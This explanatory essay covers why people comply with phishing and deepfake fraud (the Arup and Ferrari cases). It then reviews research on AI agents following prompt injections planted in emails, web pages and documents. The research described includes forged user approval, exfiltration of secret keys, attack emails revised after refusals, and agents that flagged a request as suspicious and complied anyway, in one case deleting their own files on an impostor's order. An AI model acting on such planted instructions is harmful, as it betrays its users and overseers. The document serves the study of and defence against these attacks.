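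A follow-up questionnaire suggests that the training page may have led to extra clicks by making people feel protected. Of the respondents who remembered seeing the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. In the later Swiss study, one interviewee thought the page was a feature the IT department had built to block attacks. Someone who believes this will see less risk in clicking. However, only 151 of the 1,000 people contacted completed the questionnaire, and it can't show that feeling safe caused the extra clicks.

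A larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, found a small benefit from training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. The share who clicked was on average 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than in the control group. The content of the email mattered far more, as some examples show. The last column averages the four training groups.

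| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, training |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Nearly a third of employees clicked on the email about holidays, whether or not they were in a training group. Perhaps it didn't seem like the sort of email they had learned to distrust. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

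Part of the problem is that few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and over half of the visits to it lasted less than ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who left it unfinished, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees couldn't close the hospital's compulsory annual course, but it made no detectable difference either, as people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

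The six-week Swiss study had more encouraging results for training, but not for its content. Among employees who had fallen for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) went on to fall for all three, compared with 0.7% (about one person) of those who received ordinary embedded training. Employees who received no lesson, only an email that was copied to their manager and warned of compulsory training if they failed again, did about as well as those who had been through the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly as a reminder. That would help explain why warnings, which reminded people at the moment of decision, did so well in the earlier study. But the email also contained a threat, and the researchers did not test a reminder without one.

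### Why training effects are hard to estimate

Some companies see clicks fall sharply after they introduce training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% reduction in susceptibility within six to eight months, in a programme where at least 35.5% of employees fell for an email at some point. A fall like this can have causes other than training. At the hospital, the most effective email drew about 17 times as many clicks as the least effective, so a company could easily halve its click rate by switching to less convincing emails, even if employees learned nothing. The 2025 study used random allocation and modelled the results month by month to deal with such problems, but acknowledges that this did not remove them completely.

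Comparing trained and untrained employees can be misleading if people receive training because they clicked. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined 17 rounds of simulated phishing involving 19,341 employees at a US university between 2016 and 2020. After clicking on one email and seeing the training page, people clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% after not clicking. People who click once may have been more likely to click all along, so the difference doesn't show that the training doubled their risk.

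The researchers adjusted for such lasting differences between employees. They also adjusted for the effects of earlier clicks and training on later behaviour and on the chance of further training. They estimated how much a click followed by training changed the chance of clicking next time, but their estimates vary widely.

| Adjusted for | Change in chance of clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Neither | +11.6 points |
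| Employees' earlier behaviour | +9.8 points |
| Lasting differences between employees | +1.4 points |
| Both | +7.1 points |

Hydari and colleagues think the true effect lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points. They treat 7.1 as an upper limit because their combined method may not have removed all the lasting differences. Even the lower figure means people became slightly more likely to click again. But everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the estimate can't separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the page.

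They suggest that a harmless click followed by a friendly page may teach people that clicking is safe. In the compliance threshold, this would lower L without changing how genuine the next email seemed. Two results fit this idea. People who spent longer on the page were somewhat more likely to click again than those who closed it, and the increase almost disappeared when the page clearly asked people to report such emails and included either an emotional message or an explanation of why people fall for them. However, the university did not assign these pages at random, and each went with a different phishing email, so the emails may explain part of the difference.

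In *Spot the Scam* (2026), training interventions made younger and older adults more cautious about emails but did not improve their ability to tell scams from genuine ones. Suppose someone wrongly trusts 30 of 100 scam emails and wrongly rejects 10 of 100 genuine ones. If training makes them more suspicious of every email, those errors might change to 20 and 17. This may be a good trade for a retired person who receives few important emails from strangers, but a bad one for a clerk who handles invoices. The change would look like a pure improvement in a test that sends only phishing emails, because the test would not measure how many genuine emails people reject.

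### Reporting an email after falling for it

Someone who becomes suspicious only after clicking can still limit the damage by telling the IT department. None of the four people who clicked in Distler's study told anyone, while seven of the ten who didn't click reported the email. One of the four considered using the report button but thought that doing so after clicking "would look a bit guilty". Another participant remembered falling for an earlier test and hiding it even from her husband because she felt so stupid.

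Fear of punishment may also keep people quiet. One of the four had worked for a company where employees could be fired for repeatedly clicking on test emails. They also had another reason to stay quiet, since the page that appeared after they clicked identified the email as a test and there was no attack to report. Distler worries that people who get used to closing this page and carrying on might do the same after a real attack.

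The 15-month study gives a better idea of what happens without such a page. Of the employees who fell for an email and received no training, 6% reported it immediately. Nearly all of those who reported it ticked a box admitting that they had followed the link or opened the attachment. Lain and colleagues take these reports as a sign that people had realised what had happened. Some may have realised only after submitting the form, others may have been uneasy as they filled it in, and a few may have typed a false password to test the website. The other 94% may never have suspected anything, or may have worked it out and kept quiet. The 6% is therefore a minimum for the share who became suspicious at any point, whether before or after submitting the form.

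People who don't report an email haven't necessarily believed it either. Employees reported only about 9% of the simulated emails, although they clicked on fewer than 6%. The rest include emails that people recognised and deleted, and emails they never opened. In Distler's interviews, people said they weren't sure how to report an email, or feared getting a colleague into trouble over a message that was just badly written.

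In the six-week Swiss study, the promise of a box of chocolates did not increase reporting. One of Distler's participants enjoyed the automatic congratulations for reporting, and her colleagues applauded. In the 15-month study, people who received positive feedback reported more emails afterwards, but they had to report a phishing email correctly to get it, so they may have been keener to report from the start.

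Even a low reporting rate can protect a large organisation. About 10% of the reports in the 15-month study arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, probably at least one of them within five minutes. The IT department could then protect colleagues who had noticed nothing wrong. During the last five months, employees' reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns involving 28,830 emails.

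People didn't need to be sure an email was phishing before they reported it. About a third of their reports were wrong, if reports of spam count as mistakes, but software sorted most of them, so the IT staff had only one or two emails a day to examine. An employee who isn't suspicious enough to ignore a message apparently from the boss can therefore still report it without creating much work for the IT staff. Distler's participants suggested renaming their university's reporting address, because a name like "report-a-phish" implied that they had to be certain first.

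## Two deepfake calls, one that led to payment and one that was stopped

In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong suspected that a message apparently from a senior manager was phishing. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, and soon sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Later that year, an executive at Ferrari took a call from someone imitating the chief executive's voice, became suspicious, and asked a question that ended the call.

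### The payments from Arup

The Hong Kong employee worked for Arup, a British engineering firm. In mid-January, the employee received a message purportedly from the firm's UK-based chief financial officer (CFO). Chen and Magramo's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call* reports that the employee suspected a phishing email because the message mentioned a secret transaction.

The supposed CFO invited the employee to an "encrypted" online meeting with four to six other people, according to The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*. Some looked like head-office finance staff whom the employee recognised. After a brief self-introduction, the employee mostly listened while the "CFO" gave instructions.

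Police believe the fraudsters made the whole meeting in advance from video and audio they found online. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over about a week. Roughly a week after that, the employee contacted the UK head office and learned the request was false. The police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

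The employee made 15 transfers averaging more than HK$13 million each, and a call to London before any of them could have reduced the loss. But by then the employee may no longer have had any doubts to prompt a call. Chen and Magramo report, from a police briefing, that the employee put the early suspicion aside because the people in the meeting looked and sounded like real colleagues. On that account, the employee had privately accepted the story before paying, so this was not a case of complying despite suspicion.

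This account comes from the police, who presumably got most of it from the employee. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim but told the South China Morning Post that it couldn't give details during the investigation. Reports disagree even on the employee's gender. Chen and Magramo use "he", while The Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m* (2024) uses "she". An employee who has just lost HK$200 million of company money has good reason to stress how convincing the call was. The early suspicion is easier to believe, since admitting it invites the question of why the employee didn't ring head office at once.

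### Why the call settled the doubt

Seeing a colleague's face is strong evidence only if faces are hard to fake. Suppose the employee gave the message a 20% chance of being genuine, and thought a real CFO would follow it with a meeting like this 90% of the time. The less often a fraudster could stage such a meeting, the more it should raise the 20%.

| How often a fraudster could stage the meeting | Chance that the request is genuine, after the meeting |
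|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 99.6% |
| 1 time in 10 | 69% |
| 1 time in 2 | 31% |

The belief in the first row was a reasonable guess in January 2024. Hong Kong's police had kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023 and had recorded one earlier case, in which a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans. The employee may have reasoned well from a belief that had recently stopped being true. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing, he said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), but a criminal could spend longer on it.

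The number of people in the meeting probably helped the fraud too, because five colleagues who seem to agree are more convincing than one. But they are little better as evidence that the call is real, since someone with the skill and source material to fake one colleague can probably fake the other four. Suppose a fraudster has a 1 in 10 chance of convincingly faking any one colleague. If each attempt were independent, the chance of faking all five would be 1 in 100,000, but because the same skill and material serve for all of them, it is much closer to 1 in 10.

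The meeting was a recording, so it couldn't answer questions. The fraudsters used rank to discourage them. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector, told reporters that subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses, and that scammers pretend to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their orders (*The Standard's HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*). To ask a question, the employee would have had to hold up several senior people who seemed to be in a hurry.

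Asking colleagues might not have helped much either. The fraudsters had also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, so a colleague could have said in good faith that the CFO had contacted them too.

### The question at Ferrari

The Ferrari attempt began with WhatsApp messages from someone posing as Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive. The sender mentioned a "big acquisition" and asked for the "utmost discretion", but wasn't using Vigna's usual number. According to Motor1, the executive who received the messages first became suspicious because of the number.

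The caller explained the number by saying he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential. He described a deal that might run into trouble over China and needed a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against exchange-rate changes. ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, says the executive then began to notice slightly mechanical intonations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* says the voice was otherwise good, down to Vigna's southern Italian accent.

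The caller hung up after the executive said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

The executive had noticed that the voice was slightly off, but relying on that would have been risky. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's accuracy at identifying deepfakes at 55–60%, hardly better than guessing. A real chief executive on a bad line can also sound mechanical. The question worked however good the imitation was, because even a caller with a perfect copy of Vigna's voice wouldn't have known the title.

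Both targets noticed something wrong at the start, and in both cases the fraudsters tried to dispel the doubt. The Arup employee accepted the evidence the fraudsters supplied. The Ferrari executive listened to the explanation for the strange phone number, then checked the caller's identity with a test he chose himself.

But the two cases differ in other ways. An executive who discusses books with the chief executive and calls him by his first name risks less by challenging him than a finance employee does by interrupting a meeting of superiors. The Ferrari caller was also alone and had to hold a live conversation. The Ferrari account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Ferrari opened an internal investigation but declined to comment, according to Fortune (2024). An executive who asked a similar question but accepted a clever excuse would be much less likely to appear in the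 news.

### A lawyer who vouches for the boss

More recent fraudsters seem to have planned for targets who want to check. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. The men were arrested in Europe, and extradition requests are pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

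*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method from the indictment. An employee with authority to approve large payments would get an email about a confidential deal, apparently from the chief executive, and then a phone or video call that used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive would send the employee to an outside lawyer supposedly working on the deal. The lawyer was another member of the group and would eventually tell the employee where to wire the money.

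The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms. An employee who looked one up would find a genuine profile, which would show that the lawyer existed but not that he was the person on the phone. The employee would seem to have two sources, an executive and an outside professional, but the same group was impersonating both.

One of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script for these calls. In the script, secrecy mattered for legal reasons because the company being acquired was publicly listed. The lawyer was also to say that the chief executive had expected the employee to ask whether anyone else had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and that the "answer is not yet". An employee who heard this would know of nobody in the company to talk to, and the boss would seem to have already dealt with the question. Prosecutors don't appear to have described what the employees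 who paid were thinking, so the script is evidence only of the doubts that fraudsters expected.

Experience and seniority don't necessarily protect people from fraud. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, reports that an Italian bank lost nearly €100 million after its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. In May 2024, four months after the Arup fraud made headlines around the world, Hong Kong police received a report that a trading company employee had spent almost half an hour in a video meeting with a fake CFO, who told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million.

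### What makes a check independent

The Ferrari question is a borderline case of an independent check, because the executive asked it during the fraudster's call instead of through a separate channel. It worked because he compared the answer with his own memory, which the fraudster couldn't alter. So the channel matters less than whether the fraudster could have produced the evidence the check relies on.

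| Check | How a fraudster could pass it |
|---|---|
| Look at the faces in the meeting | Fake them |
| Ask the person to turn their head | Use better software |
| Ring a lawyer whom the caller recommends | Play the lawyer |
| Ask about a private conversation | Find out what was said |
| Ring the person on a number already on file | Take over their phone, or alter the company's records |

Hong Kong's police have recommended several of these, including the head-turning test, which depends on a flaw in deepfake software that developers are likely to fix. Software that detects deepfakes is also unreliable. The Standard reported in 2024 that such tools were reaching an accuracy of just over 70%. If a tool is right 70% of the time about both real and fake videos, and an employee thinks a call is equally likely to be either, a result of "real" raises the chance that the call is real from 50% to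 only 70%, which is far too low to justify a payment of HK$13 million.

A private question is a much better check, but it can let an impostor through or fail to confirm the real person. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, someone who had broken into his mailbox could have given the title. The real Vigna might also have forgotten it, and the executive would then have needed another way to confirm who was calling. Hanging up and ringing Vigna's usual number avoids both problems. To defeat that check, a fraudster would have to take over the phone or the records that list its number, which is a different and usually harder crime than imitating a voice. Greig stressed that nobody had compromised any of Arup's systems, so a call to the CFO's usual number would very probably have reached the real CFO.

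### Call-backs and second approvals

Companies can require such a call instead of leaving it to the employee's judgement. The employee at Arup was suspicious when the first message arrived but seems to have believed the request during the week of payments, so a rule to ring back whenever suspicious might not have applied by then. Requiring a call before every large payment to a new account would have covered all five accounts, whatever the employee believed.

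A fixed rule also makes the call less awkward. If everyone has to ring back, doing so doesn't imply that this particular CFO might be an impostor. The rule only works if senior people can't waive it, because the fraudsters said the matter was confidential in every one of these cases where the request is known.

Another common rule is that two people must approve a large payment. An Australian government page on the Arup fraud recommends dividing duties this way and verifying requests with an independent source, but gives no figures on how much fraud either measure prevents. A second approver adds more protection by checking the request separately than by relying on the first approver's account. Suppose a good deepfake fools one employee in ten. If the second approver checks separately and is also fooled one time in ten, the payment goes through in 1% of attempts. If the second approver only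 asks the first, hears "I saw the CFO on video" and agrees nine times in ten, it goes through in 9%.

The $129 million indictment offers slight evidence that a second layer of checks can work. In October 2024, the group allegedly tricked an employee at a New York investment bank into authorising a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method. The indictment doesn't explain why the back office stepped in. It could have been a call-back rule, an automatic alert or an attentive clerk, and comparing two banks can't show how often any of these succeeds.

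The losses prosecutors list are also a poor guide to how well companies' rules work. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds up the six itemised losses to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. According to the indictment, the group targeted thousands of companies. Most of them presumably lost nothing, but nobody has published how many had a call-back rule, how many had an employee who refused, and how many never answered the email. A survey of the targeted companies, including those that paid nothing, could begin to show how common each of these was.

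Brinsa adds that an employee who holds up a payment should be able to count on the company's support even if the caller turns out to be the real boss. Only the company can promise this. The Ferrari executive had to apologise to a man he suspected of being an impostor before asking his question.

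## AI agents that register manipulation and still act on it

A fraudulent request may now reach an AI agent before any employee reads it. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, such as by sending email or buying goods. In some recent tests, agents described an instruction as suspicious and carried it out anyway. Researchers can read what an agent wrote before it acted, which they can't do with a fraud victim, but it is often unclear whether that text was connected to the action.

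### How planted text redirects an agent

An agent runs on a language model, which produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on all the text before it. If a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, the model writes a command to open the inbox, and a program runs the command and returns the emails as more text. The model then writes its next command, and this repeats until the task is finished. Many models also write out their reasoning before each step.

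An AI agent receives the user's request, the company's rules and any emails it reads as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that the model will treat them as part of its task. Developers train models to favour the user's instructions, but training only makes this more likely, and text alone doesn't prove who wrote it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug that developers can fix.

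An agent can't ignore everything it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that processes refunds has to consider such emails, but it is hard to know whether the approval is real.

### What counts as noticing

Researchers can study whether a model registered a planted instruction without settling whether it can be suspicious in the human sense. They have used three kinds of evidence.

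One sign that an AI agent has registered manipulation is a written flag, meaning a remark in its reasoning or messages that something looks wrong. This is the closest equivalent to a person voicing doubt during a scam call.

Some evidence that agents can recognise manipulation comes from asking them directly. Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password says every leading model can identify a phishing page if asked, according to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*. But when 1Password gave models realistic office tasks, every one made at least one critical mistake, such as an action that would have leaked a password. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that operate phones. They recognised many harmful tasks as harmful when asked, yet began nearly all of those tasks when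 told to carry them out. In that study the user was the wrongdoer, so nobody was deceiving the agent. A correct answer shows only that a model can recognise a problem when asked, not that it notices the problem while carrying out a task.

The third kind is an internal signal. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on those numbers. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight models to detect whether the agent had just read a planted instruction. Given one step with a planted instruction and one without, the probes scored the first higher 93% to 98% of the time, even for attacks and tasks that were not in their training data.

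A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Dong and colleagues checked what the signal might mean by making each model choose between paired statements at the start of its reasoning, such as that a tool's output did or did not contain a directive. In seven of the eight models, the best of these answers also predicted fairly well whether there was a planted instruction. So the information was often available to the model when it had to answer a question about it, though nobody asks such questions in ordinary use.

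### How often agents follow planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

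The attackers could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack, which real attackers usually can't. But a real attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success.

The competition provides little evidence of whether models noticed the manipulation, because the organisers switched off written reasoning for most models and did not analyse it in the rest. They replayed about 2,400 successful attacks on two versions of the model Kimi K2. The attacks worked 30% of the time on the version that reasoned in writing and 35% of the time on the one that didn't, so reasoning seems to have helped a little.

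Web agents did worse in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted persuasive text in existing replicas of six popular websites, in places that outsiders can edit, such as reviews and event details. Each of six models faced 630 combinations of task and planted text. The models clicked on the attacker's button or link in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. The rate ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. A click took the agent to a site the attacker controlled, but the researchers did not measure what it would have done there.

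All the models in these two tests date from 2025, and some newer ones resist standard attacks much better. In tests that Dong and colleagues published in August 2026, planted instructions succeeded 0.4% of the time against GLM-5.2 and 1.5% against Kimi K3, two large models released that summer. They succeeded 24% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from 2025.

Low success rates for a fixed set of attacks can understate a model's vulnerability to attacks that adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 150 emails written to make an assistant send a message its user had not authorised. As first written, the emails worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in less than 1% of cases. The researchers then had an attacking model revise each email in response to the assistant's refusals, with up to 45 tries per scenario, and 96.7% of the attacks succeeded.

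An agent may also look resistant because it never gets the opportunity to fail. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October 2026. A planted document told the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address, and the agent could save this rule in its long-term memory. In a later session, the user asked it to draft an email. Eighteen of the 29 models sent a message to the attacker at least once in ten runs. GPT-5.4 never did so in 40 runs, but it almost never sent any email, since the user had only asked for a draft. When Leong changed the request from drafting the email to sending it, GPT-5.4 sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs.

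### Planted instructions that raised no doubt

Some agents follow a planted instruction because they treat it as coming from the user. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined this with AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks. The model gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the actions induced by planted text. The paper also used an internal measure of how far an agent treated an action as authorised. This measure rose when an agent followed a planted instruction, whereas suppressed suspicion would have lowered it.

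This seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues' finding that models carry an internal signal of planted instructions. But a model could register that an instruction is in an email and also treat it as the user's. Both would be true of an instruction in an honest email that the user forwarded.

The published reasoning from TRAP includes similar cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 encountered a notice disguised as site policy and wrote that it needed to accept some terms to see the full reviews. DeepSeek-R1 assumed a planted button would reveal the rest of an email. Neither model expressed doubt. On another page, Claude Sonnet 3.7 called a friendlier planted message suspicious and told the user. The model could therefore flag a planted instruction, and it seems to have missed the first one because of its official tone.

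In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged one email as a prompt injection. The attacking model then reworked the email to include a forged earlier message from the user. Like the employee at Arup, Claude accepted the attacker's evidence, and it wrote that the user had "explicitly stated" her approval.

An agent may have no way to detect a forgery like this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that if a genuine request and a forged one look identical after every check the agent can make, it must treat them alike. It can then block more forged requests only by also blocking more genuine ones. A person choosing a compliance threshold faces the same dilemma, and only a better check avoids it. The proof doesn't show how often real requests are this hard to distinguish.

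An agent can also lose a suspicion it has already expressed. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to mislead six agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. One researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent, which ran on Kimi K2.5, saw that the underlying account number was different and refused his requests. He then opened a private channel under the same name. The agent had no record there of the earlier conversation, which a person would probably have remembered. It accepted him as the owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files when told to.

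Another agent in the study refused to give a stranger a Social Security number that appeared in an email, but sent the whole email, number included, when the stranger asked for that instead. It seems to have responded to how sensitive each request sounded, and the second sounded routine.

### Doubts that the model explained away

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) gives the clearest examples of a model noticing a bad sign and dismissing it. The researchers had models sort phishing emails from legitimate ones and told them to check mainly whether the sender's address matched the links in the message. An attacker who controls a domain can make the two match. The models passed 457 such phishing emails as legitimate, and 281 of those responses were long enough to show some reasoning.

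In about 28 of the 281 responses (10%), the model mentioned something suspicious but discounted it. In one, it wrote that part of a link "is unusual but does not override domain consistency". Similarly, the nurses in Hofling's study who noticed the overdose assumed that the doctor had a reason. Both the nurses and the model relied on a rule about what to trust, but the model's rule came from the people who had set it up, so the researchers describe the failure as obedience to a flawed instruction.

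These models only labelled emails, but a mail filter's label determines whether an employee sees the message, so a wrong label can cause harm.

### Doubts that did not stop the action

Few studies measure detection and action in the same run. The most useful is an experiment by Leong, with 693 runs of three OpenAI models. Each agent reviewed a proposed software change. The comments on the change included a planted instruction to redirect the program's data to an outside address and disclose secret keys. The agent's own rules forbade both. Leong recorded whether the agent used cautionary wording, such as "should not" or "I cannot", and whether it took any forbidden action.

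The table gives the share of runs in which both happened.

| How the attacker presented the instruction | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| As the result of a security scan | 36% | 29% | 100% |
| As an order from the security team | 58% | 0% | 68% |
| Within ordinary feedback on the software | 2% | 92% | 71% |

A caution and a forbidden action appeared together in 269 runs. When the instruction was stated openly, the agents always used cautionary wording and never followed the instruction. GPT-4.1-mini also used such wording every time the instruction looked like a security scan result, but it always followed the instruction.

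The total of 269 is too high as a count of suspicious agents that complied. In 116 of those runs, the agent only read the file containing the secret keys, which it might have done while looking into the comment. In the other 153, it went further, but we can't tell from a keyword search whether it was cautious about the planted instruction or some other part of the review, and it may have expressed that caution after acting.

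Agents behaved more safely in runs where they used cautionary wording. Leong's figures imply that all 30 runs without such wording ended in a forbidden action, compared with about 41% of the 663 runs with it. But agents also use phrases like "I cannot" and "decline" to refuse, so a refusal could itself count as caution. The Chicago experiment with the invented government agency had the same problem because it counted refusal as a sign of scepticism.

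Dong and colleagues found more cases by comparing written reasoning with internal signals. They examined 634 steps at which a probe had detected a planted instruction. In some failures, the model's reasoning never mentioned the risk, while in others the reasoning identified the risk, but this did not limit the model's next action.

*Agents of Chaos* contains no clear example of an agent that recognised a deception and went along with it. In the closest case, a stranger asked an agent called Ash to keep checking a file, and Ash started two background programs that would run indefinitely. When the stranger asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create programs that were hard to stop, but it left the two programs running. Ash recognised the harm only when asked, and it did not suspect the stranger.

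Sorting the documented cases by type gives these counts:

| What happened | Documented cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing noticed | 4 published pieces of reasoning | Korgul and colleagues; Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian |
| | 5 case studies that mention no doubt about the request | Shapira and colleagues |
| Noticed and explained away | About 28 responses | *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* |
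| Noticed and acted on regardless | 153 to 269 runs | Leong |

The counts depend on what researchers chose to record, so they can't show which failure is most common. Leong searched hundreds of runs for cautionary wording, while Korgul and colleagues published only a few examples from 948 successful attacks. In the only test that reports how often a model voiced doubt before following planted text, gpt-oss voiced none 98% of the time. This suggests unnoticed attacks could be far more common than the table implies, at least for gpt-oss.

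### Persuasion and obedience

TRAP based its planted text on seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and tested each in 540 runs. Agents clicked in 32% of runs when the text said that others had done the same, and in 31% when it appealed to consistency with past behaviour. Appeals to authority worked in 24% of runs, and appeals to a shared identity in 18%.

These figures don't show that agents respond to social pressure as people do, because every planted text used one of the principles and there was no plain request for comparison. The wording of a text may also have mattered more than the principle behind it. The type of link did matter. In a direct comparison on three models, buttons succeeded between 46% and 66% of the time and text links between 6% and 9%.

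*Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke et al., 2025) tested whether Cialdini's principles of persuasion made GPT-4o mini more likely to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 72% of requests that used one of the principles and 33% of matched plain requests. The experiment shows that persuasion can make a model comply with requests it would usually refuse. It does not show that the model had detected a deception, because the user made the request openly.

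Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried to separate persuasion from false claims of permission. They told the attacking model to use only arguments, such as the harm of doing nothing, and not to invent approval. The resulting emails rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which forged permission was much more effective. They worked 79% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model sometimes broke its instructions and claimed that the user had agreed.

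Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) also reran Milgram's obedience experiment with a language model playing the volunteers. The simulated volunteers obeyed at broadly similar rates to the real ones. But the model was continuing a story about how people behave, and an agent with access to a bank account might act quite differently from the characters it writes about.

### Whether the written doubt affects the action

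A model writes its reasoning before it acts, so hindsight can't distort that reasoning the way it can distort a victim's memory. But the reasoning may leave out what produced the action. Dong and colleagues cite several studies that found written reasoning to be an incomplete record of a model's internal computation. If so, an agent might write "this looks suspicious" because such remarks are common in text about security, while something else determines what it does next.

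A lack of written doubt is hard to interpret too. In one TRAP run, GPT-5 scrolled through an email six times and then clicked on the planted button without writing any reasoning. The planted text included a request for brief narration, which may be why. Agents can also resist an attack without flagging it. In another run, GPT-5 ignored a planted notice and never mentioned it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a version of Meta's Llama model with one that had extra training to resist prompt injection. Neither carried out any of the 4,300 planted instructions, but the ordinary version reported 90% of them to the user and the specially trained version only 55%.

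Attackers can also plant text that imitates the model's reasoning. This was the most successful of the 27 strategies in the public competition, working 4.3% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. Most of the models had reasoning switched off, so the strategy might work better or worse against models that reason in writing.

The best evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect its actions comes from Dong and colleagues, who inserted a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning at every step and measured how often difficult attacks succeeded.

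| Passage inserted in the reasoning | Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 44.0% |
| A general thought about safety | 42.5% | 33.1% |
| A thought about resisting planted instructions | 3.6% | 7.0% |

The passage about planted instructions made a very large difference, so what a model has just written can strongly influence what it does. The general thought about safety had much less effect, which may help explain how an agent can express a vague concern and carry on. The agent may need to write out what follows from the concern, for example that the instruction didn't come from the user and that it should return to the original task. In the 634 steps that Dong and colleagues examined, the attack failed 93% of the time when the agent's reasoning contained an effective defence.

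Neither result shows how a model's own passing doubt affects its actions. The researchers wrote the inserted passage to steer the model, so it worked partly as an extra instruction. The 93% figure is only a correlation, since whatever led the model to write a good defence may also have led it to refuse.

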